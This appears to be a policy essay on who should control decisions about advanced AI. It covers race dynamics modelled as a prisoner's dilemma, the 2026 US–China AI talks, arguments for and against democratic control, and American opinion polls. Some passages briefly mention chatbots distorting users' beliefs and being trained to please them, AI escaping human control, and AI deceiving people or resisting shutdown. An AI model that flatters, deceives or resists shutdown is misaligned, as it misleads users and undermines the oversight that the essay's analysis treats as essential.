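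*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI (2026)* also reaches a conditional result. If AI remains a tool, inequality rises at first and later falls back towards its old level. But if the proceeds of AI systems' work go to the systems themselves rather than to the human-owned companies that run them, the human share of the economy gradually vanishes. Whether AI may own property is therefore one of the key collective decisions, and people can still make it for now.

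Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models the feedback between institutions. In the model, visible crises use up money and experts that governments need for slower problems. Officials then delegate more to AI, lose practice at making decisions, and so delegate still more. In the simulation, people's ability to govern falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest decisions and reserving attention for the most important problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years but does not prevent it. No real institution has gone through this process, so the dates depend entirely on the equations. The simulation shows that a self-reinforcing decline would be hard to stop once it had begun, but not that it will begin.

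The best measurements so far concern individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really theirs, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some milder-sounding cases, users asked for complete romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word, and immediately asked for the next one.

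In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe problems appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Their study also cannot test whether a society is losing control of its economy or government. But users rated the worrying conversations more favorably than average. A company that trained its AI to please users might therefore make the problem worse without intending to, and a more scrupulous competitor might lose customers.

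### A race between two countries

Governments face the same pressure as the five owners. Suppose two identical countries can each develop advanced AI slowly, with careful testing, or fast. The public in each country most wants both countries to go slowly. Each government cares more about being ahead, so it would most like to go fast while the other goes slowly. The values below are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

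| What the two countries do | Value to this country's public | Value to its government |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 4 | 3 |
| This country goes fast, the other slowly | 3 | 4 |
| Both go fast | 1 | 1 |
| This country goes slowly, the other fast | 0 | 0 |

Each government does better by going fast, whatever the other does. If the other goes slowly, the government gets 4 by going fast instead of 3, and if the other goes fast, it gets 1 instead of nothing. Both therefore go fast and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

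Suppose that one of the countries becomes perfectly democratic, so that its government wants exactly what its public wants. The other government still goes fast, so the democratic country can choose between 0 and 1, and its voters reluctantly choose to race. Democratic control has changed who makes the decision in that country, but the country still races.

If both countries become democratic, slow development is possible but not certain. Let q be the chance that the other country goes slowly. Going slowly is worth 4q on average, and going fast is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1. Going slowly is better only if q is greater than one half, so two countries with cautious publics could still race if neither trusted the other to go slowly.

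A verified agreement can work even between undemocratic governments. Suppose both promise to go slowly, and inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to speed up as well. A government that cheats gets 4 if it escapes detection and 1 if it doesn't, an average of 4 − 3d. Keeping the promise is worth 3, so a government does better by keeping it if d is greater than one third. But if undetected cheating were worth 40 instead of 4, because being the only country ahead in advanced AI would let a government dominate the world, inspectors would have to catch about 95 per cent of cheats early enough.

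All this assumes that governments want to be ahead. A government that expected advanced AI to escape anyone's control would have little reason to want to be first, and persuading officials of this could slow the race without making any country more democratic. The table also assumes that the public is more cautious than its government, which may not be true everywhere.

Assadi (2025), in *Will humanity choose its future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Farming could feed more people on the same land, so farmers could outnumber their neighbours whether or not anyone preferred the farming life. Assadi names three conditions that could in principle prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among states, and a strong advantage for defenders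 over attackers. He finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid such a future without at least one of them.

In the two-country race, a world government would replace the two competitors with a single decision-maker, at the risk of the permanent tyranny discussed earlier. Strong coordination would mean an agreement like the one with inspectors. A defensive advantage would make falling behind less dangerous. If going slowly against a fast rival were worth 2 to the public instead of 0, a democratic country would do better by going slowly whatever its rival did, so democracy in one country would be enough to keep that country cautious. But a defence that stopped a rival's army might not stop a rival's misaligned superintelligence.

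Assadi's conditions also suggest a reply. Competition leaves nobody in control only under some political arrangements, and people made those arrangements. Having nobody in control is one possible answer to the question of who controls the key collective decisions, and on the causal reading it may be the most dangerous one.

### No world electorate, and little time

No institution gives the world's people a joint say. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu and India each have one vote, although India has more than a hundred thousand times as many people. The Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it cannot stop either country from racing to build advanced AI. Nearly a fifth of humanity lives in China, where citizens cannot replace their government through a competitive national election.

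The European Parliament shows that an electorate can cross borders, but creating one can take decades. The Parliament's first direct elections were held in 1979, 22 years after the Treaty of Rome founded the European Economic Community, and OpenAI has existed for only about half that long.

Existing democracies have rarely asked their voters about comparable decisions. Duvenaud says that nobody ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. Switzerland came close. Its voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons in 1962, and in 1963 they rejected a rule requiring a referendum before the army acquired any. Switzerland never built them, but it was deciding only for its own small army, and it had no rival a few months ahead of it.

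Sahoo proposes making some institutions slow on purpose. People would have to deliberate on the most important decisions even when an AI could decide faster, because they would lose the ability to deliberate if they stopped doing it. Offices that work on long-term problems would have budgets that could not be spent on a sudden crisis. These protections are sensible at home, but a country that adopts them while its rival does not could fall behind, like the owner who insists on reading every proposal. They would be much safer as part of an agreement.

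### Arms control and the US–China dialogue

Rival governments have sometimes agreed to limit their weapons. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors visit its bases. The Soviet Union was still a one-party state, and no world electorate took part. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running an enormous secret weapons programme. This contrast roughly fits the two-country race, which predicts that inspections matter more than promises. Even the missile treaty did not last, and the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

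AI is harder to inspect than missiles in some ways, because the same chips may serve a hospital one day and a military laboratory the next. The largest data centres, however, are difficult to hide. A treaty that slowed the most dangerous training would still do little about gradual disempowerment, because companies could keep handing ordinary decisions to the AI they already had.

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls them an AI dialogue. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange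 methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese state media statement in which Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control". But two months after the September agreement, the governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. In roughly the same period, OpenAI shelved one version of its leading model and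 released the next.

The race itself continues. At the same summit, Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Three days earlier, his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent thinks that American laboratories must keep their lead and that this competition would not affect the military agreement. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

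An incident channel could prevent a war over an accident, and the talks may make each side slightly more confident that the other will be careful. But neither government has announced inspections or a limit on how fast it develops AI, so both have as much to gain from racing as before. Each could also easily keep the promise about military decisions without exercising real control, for example by having an officer approve every recommendation within two seconds. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* warns that people may not notice small losses of control over military AI until they have already given up their authority, and calls for methods to detect such losses earlier.

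### Whether technology and control can be separated

The exclusive reading requires technology and control to be separate, but technology can change who is able to control anything.

Langdon Winner made the classic argument in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* One of his examples is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It was so large and expensive that only big farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think that anyone had plotted against small farmers, but the machine still gave large farms control of the industry.

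Winner distinguished technologies that can support different political arrangements, depending on their design, from technologies that practically require a particular one. Roads can connect a poor district to jobs or cut it off from them. Nuclear weapons require a strict chain of command in any country that has them, since no government could let every soldier decide when to use one.

The philosopher Mathias Risse thinks that AI is more like roads, and that it could greatly strengthen democracy if people made the effort. He draws on the political scientist David Stasavage, who argues that early rulers often shared power because they needed information. A king who did not know what his subjects' land produced could not tax them well without their cooperation. Once he had better maps and records, he needed their consent less. AI could give a government far more information than any map, but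 Risse expects well-established democracies to be safer than countries where autocracy is already a serious possibility.

AI could also push a free country in two opposite directions. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. If the state gains most from AGI, it could become a "despotic Leviathan" that watches everyone and uses software to replace officials who exercise their own judgement. If companies, gangs and private citizens gain most, the state might become an "absent Leviathan", unable to enforce its laws or provide services that people value.

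Democracy is hard to protect simply by changing who controls AI. Restricting AI to a government laboratory may strengthen a despot, and giving it to everyone may leave governments unable to carry out what voters decide. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology, new forms of citizen participation, and agencies where people keep supervising AI. Whether these measures would be enough depends partly on how fast AI improves compared with the institutions that have to adopt them.

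If AI changes who can control decisions, the exclusive reading contrasts two things that are linked. Someone who blames the five owners for a catastrophe has to explain how they came to have so much power, which will depend partly on what their AI can do. Blaming the AI leaves open why people built it and kept handing decisions to it, and the answer will involve companies, governments and the rivalry between them. A parliament that lets its army, tax office and courts depend on AI it cannot inspect has helped to decide who will control later decisions, even if it only meant to buy software.

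## Whether democracies would choose more safely

Moving the decision about advanced AI from five owners to an electorate lowers the risk only if the electorate chooses more safely. People may have a right to decide about dangers they face even if they decide badly, but the causal reading is about the results of their decisions. Some philosophers doubt that voters would produce good results.

### An argument for trying other systems

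Porter and Gibbons make the most developed case for this doubt. They start from Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which imaginary parties choose principles of justice without knowing their own wealth, religion or even generation. Because they could belong to any generation, they should choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, which includes one vote for each citizen. Porter and Gibbons reply that the parties would also care a great deal about existential risk, since extinction or permanent oppression would destroy everything the other principles protect. If democracy might not be the best system for preventing catastrophe, the parties have a reason not to make it compulsory.

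They point to voter ignorance, voter irrationality and short-termism in democracies. Learning about politics takes time and one vote almost never changes a result, so most people sensibly stay uninformed. Decades of research show that typical voters do not know basic facts about institutions and candidates, and politicians have an incentive to give them what they mistakenly want. A voter also loses almost nothing by holding a biased political belief, but may lose friends by giving it up. And politicians who want to be re-elected favour benefits that appear before the election, because the people harmed later cannot punish them.

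Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always handles existential risk best, but they do not claim to know that another system would do better. They compare the choice of a political system to betting on a horse race without having studied the horses. A bettor who sees a colt hobble past with three legs in casts has reason to doubt that it will win every race, even though the other horses may be in a worse state. They claim that people can find out which system handles the risk best only by trying alternatives, an approach they call political experimentalism. One alternative is epistocracy, which gives more power to better-informed citizens. Another is lottocracy, which replaces elections with random selection.

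They would permit an experiment only if the system protected freedom of conscience, the rest of Rawls's liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and if any political inequality also benefited the people with less power. They deny that such inequality would insult anyone's equal moral status, since Rawls himself allowed judges powers over the constitution that other citizens lack. They also accept that other arguments for democracy, such as its importance for self-respect, might outweigh theirs.

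The proposal is weakest on how an experiment would end. Voters can dismiss an elected government, but citizens who have handed power to a council of the well informed may need the council's permission to take it back. British Hong Kong was perhaps the closest thing to a liberal society without democracy. It had independent courts and a free press, but for most of its history no elected legislature. Its people kept those freedoms for as long as rulers elsewhere allowed them to, and they could not vote to repeal the national security law that Beijing imposed in 2020. A council with advanced AI would have even less reason to step down, because it could use the AI to replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise force it out.

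Experiments could also take decades. Porter and Gibbons concede that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system copes best, so people would have to judge each system by how it handled other complex, long-term problems. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) recommends adapting existing liberal institutions to the far future instead of inventing radical new ones. This is the safer course if advanced AI is close, because an adaptation that fails usually leaves elections in place.

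### How well the argument fits AI

Porter and Gibbons describe most existential risks as distant, improbable and complex. Their example is a stellar explosion, which has about a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, so no politician will win an election by promising to prevent such a catastrophe.

Many people who warn about AI would deny that the danger is distant or improbable. Evan Hubinger, for example, estimates a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 per cent of American adults thought AI as good as human experts would exist within two years. People who expect a danger in their own lifetimes can want protection from it even if they don't care about distant generations.

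Short-termism could still do harm, because the benefits may arrive even sooner than the danger. A government that lets a company go ahead might enjoy new investment and a rising stock market before the next election, and face the danger after it. But a company whose rival is four months behind has a much shorter horizon than a senator with a six-year term, so political short-termism is a poor reason to leave the decision with the company.

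Complexity is the feature that fits AI best. Porter and Gibbons use misaligned AI as their example of a risk that nobody can understand without a good grasp of difficult subjects. However, some information about AI is hidden from independent experts as well as voters. For example, a council of the best-informed citizens would have known no more than a parliament about the cryptocurrency payment that OpenAI took months to identify.

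### Crowds and shared mistakes

Some political theorists think that a large group can be wise even if most of its members are not. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore argues that including everyone makes a group better at solving problems. People with different backgrounds see a problem differently, so one person may get past a point where another is stuck, while a few brilliant people with the same training may all get stuck in the same place. Because nobody knows in advance whose perspective a future problem will require, Landemore thinks it is best to include everyone. After the group has discussed a problem, a majority vote can cancel out many of the remaining mistakes.

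The Marquis de Condorcet proved the classic result about majorities in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each is independently right with probability p. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people from n. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of this expression over every k greater than n/2.

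| Number of voters | Majority right if p = 0.55 | Majority right if p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

When 1,001 people vote independently on a choice between two options, the majority is almost certain to be right if each voter has a 55% chance of being right, and almost certain to be wrong if each has a 45% chance.

Shared errors weaken the result even when the average voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose all 1,001 voters follow the same news, which is misleading one time in five. Each voter is right with probability 0.6 when the news is good and 0.35 when it is misleading, so the average is still 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.55. But the majority is nearly always right when the news is good and nearly always wrong when it is misleading. It is therefore right about 80 per cent of the time, instead of the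 99.9 per cent expected if voters' errors were independent, and adding a million voters would not improve this.

Porter and Gibbons doubt that real voters meet Condorcet's conditions. They think that on many important questions, including existential risk, most voters are probably right less than half the time, and that the right answer is often not on the ballot. They answer arguments like Landemore's by saying that a diverse group can outperform experts only if its members are competent enough, and they doubt that electorates are. Voters can take shortcuts, such as following a party or newspaper they trust, but working out which shortcuts are reliable takes the kind of effort they tend to avoid.

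Recent American opinion supports the worry about shortcuts. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans did, while the national figure had barely moved. Both groups had been watching the same technology, so the most likely explanation is that they took their cues from party leaders, in which case millions of voters were contributing little more than two independent opinions.

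Experts share errors too, especially if they went to the same universities and work for the same companies. Condorcet's theorem is therefore less an argument for elections themselves than for a free press and rival sources of expertise. Any expert council would need both as much as an electorate does.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have already had to decide how to handle one technology that could destroy civilisation, nuclear weapons. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether such decisions are too difficult for democracy. He called the alternative "guardianship", after Plato's idea that people with special knowledge and virtue should rule. Dahl thought Americans had in effect handed nuclear strategy to guardians, but he argued that technical knowledge did not qualify anyone for the job. A physicist can estimate how many people a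 warhead would kill, but deciding how many deaths a country should risk to deter an attack is partly a moral judgement. Dahl saw no reason to think specialists make moral judgements better than other people.

Dahl's argument also applies to AI. An engineer may give the best estimate of the chance that a system is misaligned, but she has no special insight into whether a 1 per cent chance of extinction is worth accepting to cure cancer. Voters still need her estimate, and they will choose badly if they believe a wrong one. As a remedy, Dahl later proposed, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), a "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would study one issue for perhaps a year with help from experts.

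Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a president who wanted a war also used to need many soldiers willing to fight it, so either Congress or the soldiers could refuse. With nuclear weapons, a president can start a war without the consent of either, and Huemer (2020) points out that the president can order a nuclear first strike at any time, for any reason. Scarry proposes getting rid of the weapons and restoring the people's part in decisions about war.

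Scarry is right that a country can lose democratic control of its gravest decision while still holding elections. It is less clear that the public would have chosen more safely. Five of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel, had elected governments when they built them. In August 1945, Gallup found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities. In a study published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. Nearly 60 per cent approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if the alternative was an invasion in which 20,000 American soldiers would die.

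Voters have also tried to slow the arms race. In 1982 Californians approved a measure calling for the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals, but it only required the governor to write to the federal government. American voters have therefore been much more cautious about nuclear weapons that might kill them than about using them on foreigners. This suggests they would be more careful about an AI that might kill everyone than about one that seemed likely to defeat China.

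### Famine, disease and democracy

Governments have faced famines and epidemics many times, so it is easier to compare how they responded. In 1999 the economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Rulers rarely go hungry, but newspapers can expose a famine and voters can punish a government that ignores it. A famine in Bengal killed two to three million people in 1943, under British rule. India has had nothing on that scale since independence. China's famine of 1958–61 killed tens of millions, while local officials reported false harvest figures and no free newspaper could contradict them.

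Critics have proposed exceptions, such as the hunger in Niger in 2005 under an elected government. Sen also recognised a more important limit. He and Jean Drèze calculated that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, about as many extra people died in India every eight years as had died in the Chinese famine. Indian voters did not bring down governments over these deaths. Democracies may therefore respond well to a visible AI accident that kills thousands of people, but badly to a gradual loss of human influence. Voters could not learn from extinction, so democracy's ability to correct mistakes would help only if smaller accidents came first.

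The evidence from pandemics is more mixed. In January 2020 Chinese police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new disease. In a freer country, people might have heard the warning earlier. But the elected governments of the United States and Brazil then handled the pandemic badly, while those of Taiwan and New Zealand kept deaths very low for two years. A 2022 comparison of 177 countries by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found that places where people trusted their government and each other had lower infection rates, while official scores for pandemic preparedness predicted little. Such comparisons are difficult because governments count infections and deaths differently. Still, the gap between New Zealand and Brazil suggests that elections alone may not help much.

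Porter and Gibbons accept that today's democracies outperform today's dictatorships on several measures. But they argue that free institutions, such as courts and a free press, may explain this better than voting does, and that outperforming dictatorships doesn't show that democracies would outperform liberal systems nobody has tried. On climate change, they cite Stefan Wurster, who found that democracies did better mainly on environmental problems that are local or technically easy to solve, unlike those posed by AI. Di Paola and Jamieson list another problem for climate policy, "veto players", meaning people or bodies that can block a decision. In the United States, veto players would mostly help AI companies, because the companies need no permission to go ahead.

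Elections matter more than the first reply implies. In Sen's explanation, the press tells people about a famine and elections give the government a reason to care. A well-informed public that could not remove its rulers would have only the first of these protections.

### What people say about advanced AI

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gave 2,000 adults definitions of expert-level and superhuman AI before asking what should happen. The other surveys in the table asked about AI in general. They come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Gallup, and an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

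| Survey of US adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 (2,000 people) | How superhuman AI should be developed | Never, or only once proven safe and controllable 64%; as quickly as possible 5% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 (5,119 people) | The speed at which AI is advancing | Too quickly 63%; about right 19%; too slowly 2%; not sure 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 (1,320 people) | What the government has done to regulate AI | Too little 68%; about right 22%; too much 8% |
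| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | The speed at which AI is developing | Too fast 64%; about right 27%; too slow 8% |
| Gallup | Safety rules or speed | Keep the rules even if AI develops more slowly 80%; put speed first even with fewer rules 9%; unsure 11% |

The Future of Life Institute, which published the Bryson Gillette survey, campaigns against superintelligence. The survey's definitions also included critics' warnings of extreme risks. But the other pollsters, who do not campaign on the issue, found majorities of about the same size. All the respondents were American, so the surveys are weak evidence of what people elsewhere would choose.

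Answers also depend on the options pollsters offer. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. In the AI Policy Institute's (2026) survey of 1,007 likely voters, most favoured measures to deploy AI safely over an outright ban or no rules. Respondents may also support incompatible policies. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 52 per cent of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was this group's most popular approach, so some must have supported both.

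People also disagree about how to slow down. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach but agreed little on who should regulate AI. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries and 49 per cent preferred it to act independently. In the earlier example of a race between two countries, an agreement made it safe to go slowly, so nearly half of these voters rejected the policy most needed for a cautious approach.

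### Caution and competence

A cautious public can still make dangerous choices. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the German government decided, with strong public support, to close the country's nuclear power stations, and coal replaced much of the lost electricity. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, far more than the reactors were likely to have killed. A competent public would be cautious about the larger danger and would change its mind if the evidence changed.

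Some evidence suggests that caution about AI comes from knowledge. Bryson Gillette tested people on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79 per cent thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to see curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI (91 per cent compared with 68 per cent), so they were not simply more hostile to the technology. But the test covered whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down. People who already feared AI would have been more likely to get those questions right, which could explain part of the difference.

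These results complicate the case for epistocracy. Among the high scorers, 47 per cent were 55 or older and 72 per cent were white, and they tended to have higher incomes, so giving them extra votes would favour richer, older white people. Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, discusses the worry that knowledgeable citizens may have other characteristics that make their decisions worse. It would also matter how the government identified knowledgeable citizens. Of people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46 per cent supported unrestricted development, so choosing voters by reputation could produce a much less cautious electorate than choosing them by examination.

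Deliberation might improve the public's knowledge without excluding anyone. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them question experts and talk in small groups, then survey them again. In *America in One Room*, a 2019 experiment, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national politics. The share of Republican participants who wanted to require undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from nearly 80 per cent to about 40 per cent. This shows that people can change their minds about a bitterly disputed subject, but not that their new opinions were correct.

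Deliberations about AI have mostly dealt with narrower questions. In 2019 two citizens' juries in England considered whether it matters more for an AI's decisions to be accurate or easy to explain. The jurors preferred accuracy in medicine, but for recruitment and criminal justice they thought explanations at least as important, a sensible distinction to reach after only a few days' work. In 2023 a forum for Meta brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants in a similar event on superintelligence would have to rely heavily on their briefing papers, and a mistake in those papers would be the kind of shared error that extra voters cannot correct.

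### Kemp's case against concentrated power

Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, thinks that leaving such decisions to the powerful is the greater danger. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies collapse, he calls societies built on domination "Goliaths". They arose where rulers could seize and store a resource such as grain, monopolise weapons, and prevent people from leaving. Kemp argues that these societies undermine themselves as inequality grows, rival elites compete for status and wealth, and rulers take more from their subjects and fight each other. Eventually a drought or an invasion that they might once have survived brings them down. In his view, the same pursuit of power now drives the development of nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and AI, and relatively few states and companies create most of the danger.

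His remedies include limits on private wealth and much greater use of citizens' assemblies and juries. He has asked whether a citizens' jury overseeing the oil companies would have let them hide what they had learned about climate change. Surely it would not have, because jurors who would suffer from the harm and receive none of the profit have little reason to conceal it. The same would be true of a jury that saw an AI company's safety tests. Wider participation also has some historical support. The archaeologist Peter Peregrine compared ancient societies that suffered climate disasters and found that those with broader political participation were more resilient.

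But ordinary people also contribute to the dangers that Kemp describes. In 2018 the French government abandoned a fuel tax increase after huge protests by the *gilets jaunes*, many of whom could not easily afford to pay more. The government then set up an assembly of 150 randomly chosen citizens, which recommended ambitious climate policies. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The assembly was more willing to accept restraint than the protesters had been, perhaps because it had time to design policies that seemed fair, but it could not force the government to adopt them. Porter and Gibbons rank randomly chosen assemblies among the most promising democratic reforms, but object that they usually only advise. They add that an assembly that screened out the most ignorant citizens might do even better.

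Porter and Gibbons's other doubts about reform are less damaging to Kemp. They argue that guardians for future generations, or quotas for young legislators, might make democracies care more about the future without making them better informed. An assembly that spends months questioning experts at least addresses ignorance directly. Such an assembly may itself count as democratic. *Democracy and anthropic risk* defines democracy as any inclusive way of choosing in which the society's own members determine the result, and a randomly selected assembly could qualify if everyone had an equal chance of selection.

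Huemer, by contrast, calls freedom combined with technology an existential risk. He argues that free societies have more crime and that criminals become more dangerous as their tools improve. An assembly could do little about a lone killer with a cheap enough weapon. But Kemp's argument is much stronger for advanced AI as long as only a few rich companies can build it.

### Response risk

Leaders can use fear of catastrophe as an excuse to take more power, a tendency Kemp calls the "stomp reflex". After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, the German government suspended civil liberties through an emergency decree that remained in force until the Nazis fell. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree during the pandemic without setting an end date. *An Anthology of Global Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against a catastrophe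 will do more harm than good, and recommends democratising judgements about existential risk to reduce that danger.

Responses to AI could also do harm. A worldwide ban might require surveillance, and a government that believed a rival was weeks away from superintelligence might bomb the rival's data centres and start a nuclear war. The government might also be mistaken, since it would have to act on incomplete evidence about what an AI could do.

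Democracy is only a partial protection, because frightened voters may want drastic measures. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Senate voted 98 to 1 for the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance. Time limits on emergency powers do not always work either. A US national emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, but presidents kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. If a law lets an official halt a training run, the halt should therefore apply only to that run and lapse unless a separate body votes to extend it.

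### Jonas on restraint

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas doubted that democracies would restrain themselves in time. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology has given people a duty to keep genuine human life possible in the future. He thought that when the stakes are that high, people should give more weight to predictions of disaster than of benefit. But parliaments answer to living voters, and future people have no vote and no lobby. Jonas thought that a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny would, in some respects, impose the necessary sacrifices more easily than a democracy could.

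A tyrant who has the power to impose restraint may not use it. Soviet planners did not answer to voters, yet they diverted so much river water to cotton fields that most of the Aral Sea dried up. Jonas's doubt about voters is harder to answer. Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to go slowly, but Gallup's question mentioned only slower development, not personal sacrifices such as a smaller pension or a longer wait for a medicine. The French protests suggest that support for restraint can shrink once people see what they would have to give up.

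Voters could adopt Jonas's rule in advance by making it harder to approve a dangerous project than to reject one. Suppose an elected legislature and a random assembly each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe AI and a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe one. If both must approve, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of approving an unsafe AI falls to 4 per cent. The chance of rejecting a safe one rises to 36 per cent, and some people would go without medicines they badly needed as a result. Developers can resubmit a rejected project the following year with better evidence. The second vote would add little protection, however, if both bodies relied on the same company for information.
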